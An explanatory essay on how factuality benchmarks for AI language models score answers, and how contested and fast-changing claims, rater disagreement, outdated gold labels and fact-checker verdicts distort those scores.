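# Evaluating factual accuracy on contested and fast-changing topics

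## How a factuality score is made, and what contested and changing claims do to it

A factuality evaluation tests how much of what an AI language model writes is true. Testers ask the model questions, compare its answers with verdicts they treat as correct, and report the result as a percentage. Developers use these percentages to compare models, and some researchers also use them as a reward in training.

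This method is hard to object to when the claim is the date the Titanic sailed. It causes problems with claims that people dispute, as in much of politics, and with claims that stop being true, as in much of the news. Both kinds are scored the same way as the Titanic claim, and their labels look just as certain.

The simplest tests use short questions, each with one stored answer that the test treats as correct, called the gold label. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Long answers are harder to grade because they mix true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for scoring model-written biographies and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on a whole paragraph, or even on a sentence, doesn't record that mix.

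### One answer from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and the chatbot replies:

"Calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The number is 119, which also reaches the fire service. The hospital may charge for treatment, and officials have privately discussed changing the system. The government should explain this better to visitors."

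The question and the opening error come from a Japanese test set that Niwa, Yamada and colleagues built from misleading information on social media for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). The rest of the reply is invented for the example.

The testers first split the reply into claims, each making one statement that a reader could check without seeing the rest. Niwa and colleagues use a small language model to split the sentences, replace pronouns with names, restore missing context and check that each claim is concrete enough to verify. For example, it turns "which also reaches the fire service" into "The number 119 in Japan also reaches the fire service." The same reply may be split differently on a second run. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran one automatic scorer twice over the same responses and got identical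 claim lists for fewer than half of them.

The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually by web search. Human raters do not know Japanese ambulance charges by heart. A language model may not know them either, and it has seen no training data from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. For each claim, Niwa and colleagues ran a search, kept only pages from a list of 1,397 domains (government offices, newspapers, listed companies and sites that Wikipedia cites repeatedly), and showed the raters up to ten of those pages.

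A rater is a person or a model that judges the claim. Three professional raters labelled every claim in the Japanese set as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, with a separate label for opinions and other statements that nobody could verify. On the invented reply the result would look something like this:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. | Refuted |
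| The number for requesting an ambulance in Japan is 119. | Supported |
| The number 119 in Japan also reaches the fire service. | Supported |
| The hospital may charge for treatment. | Supported |
| Officials have privately discussed changing the ambulance system. | Not enough evidence |
| The government should explain the system better to visitors. | Opinion, not scored |

The usual score is precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the number of scored claims T. Here that is 3/5, or 60%. FActScore is the same fraction, averaged over the prompts the model answered.

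The 60% score may mislead for two reasons. First, the claim about private discussions might be true, but it counts against the model as much as the false claim does. Leaving it out would raise the score to 75%. Second, the one refuted claim is the answer to the question, so a reader who wanted to know whether the ambulance was free would be misinformed. Niwa and colleagues had their raters mark each claim's importance for this reason. Only about a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, so an unweighted average mostly reflects claims that don't.

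Precision also favours models that write very little. One of the six models Amatya and colleagues tested averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography but had the highest precision. Many evaluations therefore add a recall term, min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and report F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 4, the ambulance reply has a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. With K = 6, its F1 drops to 0.55. Amatya and colleagues also shifted F1 by more than 0.1 on identical responses by changing K.

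### When the rater is a model

Human labels are expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, and replies in their set averaged 11.3 claims, so labeling an average reply cost roughly $85. Large evaluations instead use a model judge, a language model that labels each claim based on the retrieved evidence.

Model judges depend heavily on the evidence retrieved for them. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.549 and 0.600 against the human labels in the Japanese set. These scores are macro-F1, an average over the three labels, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.313. When given the deciding passage, the two models scored 0.770 and 0.753. Four smaller open models seemed to treat surrounding text as evidence when Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full reply as context. The share of claims that one of them labeled as supported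 rose from 54% to 93%.

A factuality score depends as much on the choice of evidence as on the choice of judge. Amatya and colleagues studied five training methods meant to make models more factual, and found that evaluation choices changed the scores more than any of the methods did. When they re-checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. On TruthfulQA, a short-question test of common misconceptions, swapping one judge for another changed up to a third of the labels.

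The automatic judge is also wrong more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. Where both human annotators agreed on a label, it was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many of the claims it labeled "unsupported" were supported.

### How much do the raters agree?

A label is only as good as the agreement behind it, and raw percentages flatter the raters. Two people who label claims at random will still match some of the time, and they will match very often if nearly every claim gets the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

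κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of claims on which the two raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Here are two invented sets of 100 claims:

| | Even mix of labels | Mostly supported |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "supported" | 40 | 85 |
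| Only rater A chooses "supported" | 10 | 5 |
| Only rater B chooses "supported" | 10 | 5 |
| Both choose "not supported" | 40 | 5 |
| Observed agreement, Pₒ | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement, Pₑ | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The raters in the second set agree more often but have the lower kappa. Agreement and kappa can also diverge in real data. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 92% of answers, with a kappa of 0.67, and that a model judge agreed with the annotators' majority on 92% as well, but with a kappa of 0.46.

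*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) notes that a common rule of thumb sets the minimum kappa at 0.60, and that many texts recommend 0.80. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, the two annotators, both co-authors, agreed on 78% of claims, for a kappa of 0.50. The prompts were requests for biographies and general facts, so the disagreement probably came from the difficulty of checking claims rather than from politics. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the raters are right, so two people who make the same mistakes or support the same political party can reach a kappa of 1.

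### Contested claims and changing claims

A contested claim is one on which informed people disagree, either about whether it is true or about who has the authority to decide. One example is "Fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes," from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of what models should do when search results disagree. One page reports that fasting brought weight loss and lower insulin needs in a few small studies, while another advises people with diabetes against it. Further searching mostly turns up more pages on both sides, and there is no agreed authority to decide between them.

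A claim that changes over time can still be judged reliably. According to one source in the same study, 258 people had visited the International Space Station as of May 2022, and according to another, 279 had as of March 2024. These numbers don't conflict, because both can be right, but each must be given with its date.

Contested and changing claims call for opposite behaviour. Cattan and colleagues want a model to lay out the competing views on fasting neutrally, but to give only the latest count of visitors to the space station. A reply fails if it presents an old count and a new one as two sides of a debate. Models don't find it easy to tell the cases apart, though. When Khatri and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the five categories of conflict from Cattan and colleagues' study, it matched the expert label on 70% of queries.

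Standard scoring does not handle contested claims well. The method Min and colleagues developed assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts count equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting those assumptions, and they wrote that the method does not apply to debatable facts.

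Other pipelines keep disputed claims but don't record the dispute. Under a judge prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026), a paper on scoring long answers, a claim is labeled "not enough evidence" if some sources support it and others contradict it. The same label covers claims nobody can verify, and a simple precision score counts both kinds against the model. Niwa and colleagues resolve disagreements between "supported" and "refuted" by majority vote, so a two-to-one split among raters can produce the same gold label as a unanimous vote.

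Test designers sometimes pick a side, apparently without noticing. The prompt that Cattan and colleagues wrote for sorting conflicts uses the question of Israel's capital as an example of misinformation, treating Jerusalem as the correct answer and a source that gives Tel Aviv as wrong. Israel calls Jerusalem its capital, but most governments do not recognise it as such and keep their embassies elsewhere. The question therefore belongs in the prompt's own category for contentious topics. Khatri and colleagues later copied the prompt word for word, including this example, to test a new batch of models.

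Changing claims cause errors that are harder to notice, because a gold label can go out of date. Suppose a tester writes the gold label "279" for the space station in March 2024. A model with a knowledge cutoff in mid-2022 answers 258 and fails, which is fair. A model that searches the web today finds a later, higher count and also fails, even though it is right. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a test that still listed China as the most populous country after India had overtaken it. Niwa and colleagues judged that 46% of the questions in their set had answers that could change, and they gave each label a reference time, the date for which it is correct.

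Some claims are both contested and changing, and a casualty count in a war is the clearest case. The main source for the number of Palestinians killed in the war in Gaza is Gaza's health ministry. Reuters (2026) reported on 30 January that the United Nations had long accepted the ministry's figures, while Israel had cast doubt on them because Hamas ran the ministry. That day Israeli media, citing senior military officials, reported that the army now accepted a toll of around 70,000. The army then denied having accepted the ministry's figures, according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026). The dispute over who may judge the count had appeared settled, but it resumed within about a day.

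The ministry's toll also kept rising. It stood at over 71,000 in that Reuters report, passed 73,000 by mid-June, according to AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026), and had reached 74,772 by 26 November, according to Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*. The figure leaves out the missing and those who died of war-related illness or accidents, as Camino Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*, and it does not separate civilians from combatants.

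A tester could add a source and a date to the item so that anyone can check it: "According to the Gaza health ministry, the toll was 74,772 as of 26 November 2026." But the new claim is about what the ministry reported, and the person who asked wanted to know how many people had died.

### Four ways out

Evaluators respond to contested and changing claims in four broad ways. The first is to score only questions with a single settled answer. The second is to have professional fact-checkers set the labels, since judging disputed claims is their job. The third is to score how well the model handles the evidence and the disagreement, rather than assign each disputed claim a single verdict. The fourth is to date every label and keep updating it.

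People who hold these views disagree on five questions. How far do labels depend on raters' existing beliefs? Does scoring for truth favour one political side? When is a scientific claim settled enough to score? How quickly do labels go out of date, and how much less reliable does that make the scores? And can a model be trained to retain established facts while still learning new ones?

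## The case for scoring only questions with one settled answer

The simplest way to avoid arguments over labels is to ask only questions that have one settled answer. People who favour this approach argue that a factuality score is meant to measure the model. If two competent judges would mark the same answer differently, part of the score depends on which judge the tester hired. Part of it also depends on the age of the test if the right answer has changed since the tester wrote it down. Nobody reading a leaderboard can separate these effects from the model's own mistakes, so the tester should leave out disputed and changing questions.

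Including contested questions can greatly distort a test's scores. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions in a test concern political disputes, and the tester marks one party's answer as correct on all 20. Two models that do equally well on the other 80 could finish 20 points apart if one sides with the tester on every disputed question and the other on none. A developer who used that score as a training reward would teach the next model to side with the tester too.

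### Turning the rule into a test

OpenAI turned this view into written rules for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each question had to be narrow enough to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the writer had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season. Writers could not simply add "as of 2023" to a question whose answer might change, which Wei and colleagues thought would make the set contrived. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a newer benchmark, similarly requires each of its recall questions to ask about a static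 fact or contain a date.

A second person then answered each SimpleQA question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether the answer was indisputable and would stay the same over time. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second person doubted either point.

To estimate how many errors remained, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to a third person. The automatic grader marked 56 of this person's answers wrong. Fifteen of those were the grader's mistakes and thirteen were the third person's. The other 28 revealed real faults in the data, giving an estimated error rate of about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. In another, the Pacific National Exhibition had displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in two different years, so the question had two right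 answers. Neither topic is politically controversial, yet both questions had passed two rounds of checking.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, reviewed the set again for *SimpleQA Verified* and kept 1,000 questions. They made most of their cuts for reasons other than wrong labels, removing near-duplicates (119 questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), questions that relied on websites that restrict AI crawlers, and questions of overrepresented types. Of the 1,218 that remained, they dropped another 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted.

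The 12% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 3%. When Haas and colleagues cut near-duplicates and overrepresented types of question, they preferred to keep questions that leading models answered incorrectly. Every good model will seem to get a mislabeled question wrong, so this procedure probably raised the share of bad labels.

They also replaced many exact numbers with ranges. The original label for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was 8,282, so a model that answered 8,333 was marked wrong. The new label accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top scorer at the time, had an F1 of 54.0 before the team dealt with conflicting sources and exact numbers, and the same model had 58.4 afterwards. On the finished test, it led GPT-5, in second place, by only 3.3 points. Cleaner labels presumably help every model, so the ranking may well be sound, but the absolute scores are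 less reliable than reporting them to one decimal place implies.

### Settled according to whom?

SimpleQA treats an answer as settled when people who look it up agree. TruthfulQA, an older test, uses evidence to decide what is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions to elicit popular misconceptions on topics including health, law and conspiracy theories. Under their standard, a claim is true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". "Libras have friendly personalities" is therefore false, regardless of how many people believe in astrology. A model also fails if it answers that the US government caused 9/11, or that cold weather shows global warming to be a hoax.

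Many people would dispute those last two labels, but Lin and colleagues score the questions anyway because reliable public evidence supports one side. They compare their standard to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. This lets the test cover some politically charged subjects, but it also makes "every competent judge would agree" partly circular, since a judge who rejects the evidence no longer counts as competent. That circularity seems acceptable for 9/11 but is harder to defend as the evidence gets weaker.

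Even on these questions, people did not always agree. One outside researcher disagreed with 7 of 100 sampled labels. A second, who had internet access, answered 250 of the questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspected that haste explained some of the disagreement.

### Guessing, silence and the scores of current models

Testers also have to decide how to score a model that declines to answer. TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that said nothing else would get a perfect score for truth, and Lin and colleagues had to measure informativeness separately. Plain accuracy, by contrast, encourages guessing because it scores a wrong answer the same as a blank.

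One remedy Wei and colleagues describe is to deduct d points for each wrong answer. A model with probability q of being right then gains q − d(1 − q) points on average by answering, which is above zero only if q is greater than d/(1 + d). With d = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with d = 9, when it is more than 90% sure.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses d = 1 in its test of settled facts, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or discards ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The models cannot search the web and are told that declining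 is better than answering wrongly.

If c answers are correct, i incorrect and p partly correct, and the model declines n questions, the two main measures are:

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + n)

"Hallucination rate" = i / (i + p + n)

The second formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator to isolate what a model does when it doesn't have the answer. If a model answers 95% of the questions correctly and makes up answers to the rest, only 5% of its answers are false, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never says it doesn't have the answer. On a harder set of questions, it would give far more false answers.

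The name of this measure is easy to misread, however. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's rate does not mean that 59% of its answers were false, and it ranked second among all models in accuracy. A model with the same rate that got 70% of the questions right would give false answers to about 18% of all the questions.

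The table below compares four models on the current version of the test. The published figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' running leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and those for the other three models come from the firm's 28 October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
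|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Fable has by far the best net score, but it gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Carbon. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equal, and if it does more, Carbon is better. The ranking therefore depends on a value judgement about errors, even when nobody disputes any of the labels.

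Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. In November 2025, the best net score Jackson and colleagues reported was 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. Fable scored 67 on a newer version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) also revised ambiguous and erroneous questions for that version, so this test needed repairs within a year, as SimpleQA had.

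### Does the narrow test measure enough?

Tests that score only questions with one settled answer can give consistent results. Artificial Analysis reports that, across 86 models, net scores on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. The ranking barely depends on which set of questions the tester uses, and there is little sign that models gained by memorising the public ones. A test with many disputed labels would be unlikely to give such consistent results.

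Requiring one settled answer limits what the questions can cover. An automatic classifier put 709 of SimpleQA's questions, about one in six, under politics, but every one of them had to have an indisputable answer. That rule allows a question about who governed the Indian state of Assam in early 1949 but excludes one about whether immigration lowers wages, the kind of question on which a biased or careless answer could affect a vote.

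The grading rules may also reward models for choosing one answer when they shouldn't. *SimpleQA Verified* counts a reply that offers several candidate answers as not attempted unless it commits to one. This makes sense for a date of birth, but a good reply to a contested question, such as whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, sets out the competing views and may have no reason to choose between them.

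A settled answer can also change, even when the question specifies a year. The answer to "Who won the 2004 Tour de France?" was Lance Armstrong, as any newspaper archive would confirm, until cycling's governing body took away his titles in 2012 and named no replacement. A question writer in 2010 would have had no reason to doubt the label. TruthfulQA includes a question about which relatives a person may not marry in California, and the state's legislature could change that answer at any time. Researchers have since found outdated labels in TruthfulQA.

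These tests are also less useful for evaluating chatbots that search the web, which many people now use. Haas and colleagues found that models with access to tools scored nearly perfectly on their questions, so they recommend the test only for measuring what a model remembers. Chatbots that search are more likely to differ in how they handle conflicting sources, and these tests deliberately exclude questions on which sources conflict.

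Defenders of the view can accept all of this and still prefer a valid measure, even a narrow one, to a broad measure that isn't valid. OpenAI needed two people per question to get the error rate on trivia down to about 3%, and a later team still found plenty to repair. Labels on immigration or war would be far less reliable, and adding them would ruin a score that is currently meaningful. If half the readers reject the labels behind a score that covers politics, they can't learn anything about the model from it.

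This reply is convincing about what belongs in a single score, but it doesn't justify how people read that score. A leaderboard that reports "factuality" or "hallucination" encourages readers to assume that the top model is also the most reliable on vaccines and elections, which the test doesn't check. There is some reason for doubt even with settled facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports that 16 models were often inconsistent when given the same factual questions alone and within a more complex request. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly, then get it wrong in an account of his life. If accuracy doesn't carry over reliably from a short answer to a long one, nobody should assume that it carries over to a political dispute.

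To show that it does, researchers would first need disputed questions they could score without taking a side. They could use claims that were in dispute when the models answered and that later evidence settled to both sides' satisfaction. Such claims are hard to find. The Israeli army, for example, appeared to accept the Gaza death toll, but only briefly. Researchers could also score the checkable parts of a dispute, such as what a study reported or what a bill contains, and keep only the labels that judges from opposing camps agree on.

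Researchers would then test a few dozen models on both the settled and the disputed questions. Because stronger models tend to do better on almost everything, the settled score would have to predict accuracy on disputed questions among models of similar general ability. Training one model to do better on settled questions, then checking whether its errors on disputed ones also fall, would provide better evidence. Researchers would also have to check which side the remaining errors favour, since a model that makes few mistakes can still make nearly all of them in one party's favour.

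## The case for letting professional fact-checkers set the labels

People ask chatbots whether a minister's figures are right even when no one scores the replies, so some evaluators want to score them using labels from professional fact-checkers.

Fact-checkers have a good claim to setting the labels because they show their work. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) describes the usual routine. A journalist picks a newsworthy claim, often asks the speaker to explain it, traces its origin, consults experts and nonpartisan data, and publishes the steps and sources. A reader who doubts a label can then look up the article behind it. The International Fact-Checking Network, a professional body launched in 2015, has a code of principles that also covers funding and corrections. An outlet can revise a verdict in public, as PolitiFact did when it withdrew one on the origin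 of COVID-19.

The labels also already exist. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, report that over 400 fact-checking organisations publish about 110,000 checks a year. Researchers most often use the archive of PolitiFact, an American outlet that has graded political claims since 2007 on a six-step scale: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and "Pants on Fire".

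### Taking one political claim apart

"Crime has soared under this government" sounds like one claim with one answer. Suppose the government took office in 2021 and the figures, invented for this example, look like this:

| Year | Offences recorded by police, per 1,000 people | Offences estimated from a survey of victims, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 80 | 150 |
| 2021 | 70 | 125 |
| 2025 | 84 | 120 |

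A fact-checker who uses police records finds a 20% rise in crime since the government took office, while one who uses the survey finds a 4% fall. Both measures are respectable. Police records miss crimes that nobody reports, and they go up when the police get better at recording. Surveys pick up unreported crime but leave out murder, because its victims can't be surveyed.

The starting year matters as much as the measure. Counting from 2019 shrinks the rise in recorded crime to 5% and increases the survey's small fall to 20%. The speaker can call 2021 the obvious starting point because the government took over then, but the government can reply that the pandemic had kept crime unusually low that year.

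The figures may also change. Suppose the statistics office finds that one police force counted some offences twice, and cuts the 2025 figure from 84 to 77. The rise since 2021 halves to 10%, and recorded crime is now lower than in 2019. A fact-check written before the revision was right on the figures available at the time.

Most listeners will also hear "under this government" as an accusation, though it could mean only that crime rose while the government was in office. To test that accusation, researchers would have to estimate how much crime there would have been under a different government. They can sometimes convincingly estimate the effect of a single policy by comparing regions that adopted it with regions that didn't, but they can rarely estimate the effect of a whole government convincingly.

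| Claim contained in the sentence | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Police recorded 20% more offences per person in 2025 than in 2021. | Yes, as of a stated date |
| The victim survey found 4% fewer over the same years. | Yes, within the survey's margin of error |
| 2021 is the fair year to start from. | No, though evidence can show that 2021 was unusual |
| The government caused the rise in recorded crime. | In part, and mostly for single policies |
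| A rise of 20% counts as "soaring". | No, this is a value judgement |

To give the whole sentence one grade, a fact-checker has to weigh these rows against each other, and the statistics don't determine the weights. "Half True" might mean that the figures are right and the blame is unproven, or that one measure rose and the other fell. A model that answers "Mostly False" may match the fact-checker on every row and still be marked wrong.

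In the 2024 British election, the Labour Party said its plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy bills from 2030. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, which cites a fact-check, the figure was out of date and came from a report that had not assessed Labour's plans. That report estimated that an average household's electricity bill would be about £300 lower in 2030 than in July to October 2023, provided the UK met its decarbonisation goals. A voter who heard "£300" could not tell what the baseline was, that the saving depended on meeting those goals, or that the figure described someone else's scenario.

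The wording of a test question can also determine which answer counts as correct. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, describes a quiz that asked chatbots what portion of US households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The quiz's answer is less than 1%, based on a Department of Agriculture figure of 0.19%. That label is defensible for that question, but the answer would be far larger if the question were about families who struggled to afford enough food at some point in the year, which is roughly what many people mean by child hunger.

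### Can anyone grade claims like these?

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers often grade claims they shouldn't. They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact and rate predictions about events that haven't happened. They attributed both practices to the mistaken belief that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate. A fact-checker who believes this will tend to see a politician who reads the evidence differently as a liar.

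According to Nieminen and Sankari, the critics also objected that claims about causes are hard to check. They argued that fact-checkers don't choose claims systematically, so a tally of their ratings can't show which politician is more honest, and that deciding how much context a claim needs is a political choice that people can dispute.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had a selection problem too. They had drawn examples from several outlets, including some that didn't check facts regularly or consistently, and they hadn't counted how often the faults occurred. Amazeen presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. On the tallies, Amazeen answered that fact-checks exist to inform people about claims, not to establish who lies most.

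Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because fact-checkers who share a political bias would agree with each other just as fact-checkers with access to the truth would. The logic is sound and also applies to kappa. But the plausibility of the bias explanation depends on the claim. Shared politics is a poor explanation when two outlets trace a photograph to the same fire in 2020, but a reasonable suspicion when both rate a warning about the national debt as Mostly False.

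Nieminen and Sankari later counted how often such problems occurred in a random sample of 858 PolitiFact fact-checks. They found that 279 (33%) gave one rating to a statement containing several claims, and 92 (11%) rated claims that nobody could check in practice, such as predictions and vague statements. At least 57% had neither problem. The critique therefore fits a large minority of PolitiFact's work, and a tester could filter those items out. Nieminen and Sankari did not examine whether the ratings were correct.

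Nieminen and Sankari recommend splitting bundled claims. If a politician calls an opponent "an ex-convict and an immigrant", the fact-checker should publish two ratings. Automatic scorers split long answers for the same reason. Uscinski and Butler were less sure that splitting always works, because two accurate statements can be misleading together. For example, a speaker might compare politicians' average salary with teachers' using figures that are correct but not comparable. Nieminen and Sankari would rate the comparison as a separate claim, which seems right, although someone still has to judge whether the figures are comparable.

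### Where fact-checkers agree with each other

Lim's 2018 study compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker rated statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. The two agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements, according to a summary in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). Agreement also varies by topic. A 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser found that three American fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

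Lee and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes, which covers rumours as well as politics, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. They found a matching PolitiFact claim for 749 of the Snopes claims, and the two outlets gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6%.

Lee and colleagues then read the 228 mismatches by hand. In 98 cases the mismatch arose from different rating systems, since Snopes has labels such as "Scam" and "Miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks. In 59 the outlets focused on different things. Both found, for example, that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, but Snopes rated the claim False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. In 57 the claims weren't quite the same. Nearly all the rest were due to timing, and only one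 case was a real contradiction.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two outlets agree very well, which seems fair as a judgement of the fact-checkers' honesty and competence. But a test needs a single gold label, and a model that answers "False" to the pay claim is correct according to only one of the outlets. The two matched on 80% of claims, excluding the 98 cases where their rating systems were incompatible. A model that scores well above 80% against one outlet's exact grades has probably learned that outlet's rating habits.

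The outlets differ more in which claims they choose to check. Only 6.4% of Snopes claims had a match at PolitiFact, and Lim found that the two outlets in the 2018 study overlapped on only 10% of the statements. The mix of verdicts also differs, with Snopes rating 28.65% of its claims True or Mostly True and PolitiFact 10.95%. A model that rates every claim false will therefore score higher on PolitiFact's archive than on Snopes's, and a tester who doesn't correct for this may mistake the model's bias for accuracy.

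A cautious tester could keep only the claims that two outlets rate identically. With Snopes and PolitiFact, that would leave about 4.5% of the Snopes archive, probably weighted towards the most obvious falsehoods. The test would still be about politics, but it would include few of the claims that people argue about.

### How well do models reproduce the verdicts?

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed recent test, reported in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek claims dating from 2007 to October 2024, each with the name of whoever made it, and asked for one of PolitiFact's six grades or "not enough information". Standard models were tested on about 12,000 claims, and models that reason at length or search the web on about 6,000. They scored the models by macro-F1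 over the six grades, on which random guessing would score at most about 0.17.

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. The best model reached 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues instead gave it summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

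The models scored low when answering from memory, but they may still have been able to tell true from false. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only options were true and false. On the six-step scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for claims rated True to 47% for those rated Mostly True. Using that scale partly requires guessing where PolitiFact draws the line between neighbouring grades, and human fact-checkers also differ there. All 15 models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

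Saju and colleagues tested five models on a much wider range of claims, 61,514 in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with 73% of its verdicts correct, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker open model, got 63% of its verdicts right and declined only 10% of the claims. Across all the claims, including those they declined, GPT-4o was correct on about 42% and Llama on about 56%. As on tests of settled facts, the ranking depends on how the tester scores refusals.

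Combining many outlets also meant converting their verdicts into five common grades, which lost some distinctions. For example, PolitiFact's "Half True" became "Partly False/Misleading", so a statement that is half true and half false gets the same grade as one whose figures are all correct but which leaves a false impression. A good answer would explain these two faults differently.

Saju and colleagues also found that all five models made more mistakes on claims phrased as facts than on claims phrased as opinions. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims and put 60% of them in the opinion group. That share is surprisingly high for an archive of fact-checks, since Nieminen and Sankari count opinions as uncheckable and found few uncheckable claims of any kind at PolitiFact. GPT-3.5 probably sorted the claims more by the speaker's tone than by whether they could be checked.

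### When the verdict is one search away

The 0.90 that DeVerna and colleagues report can be explained by models copying PolitiFact's verdicts. Each summary they supplied ended with the verdict, and their system placed the right summary among the top three 96% of the time, so a model could score nearly full marks by matching the claim to its summary and repeating the last few words. DeVerna and colleagues take the result to mean that models can reach the correct label when they have good evidence, but the experiment can't show that because they never gave the models the evidence without the verdict. Running the test again with the verdicts removed would show how much of the gain depends on them.

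Web search lets the answer leak in the same way. When given no summaries, GPT-4o's search version linked in 46% of its answers to the PolitiFact article that supplied the gold label, and the mini version did so in 44%. Suppose a model judges 30% of claims correctly by itself, but finds and copies the published verdict for half of them. Its score rises to 65% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), even though its judgement has not improved.

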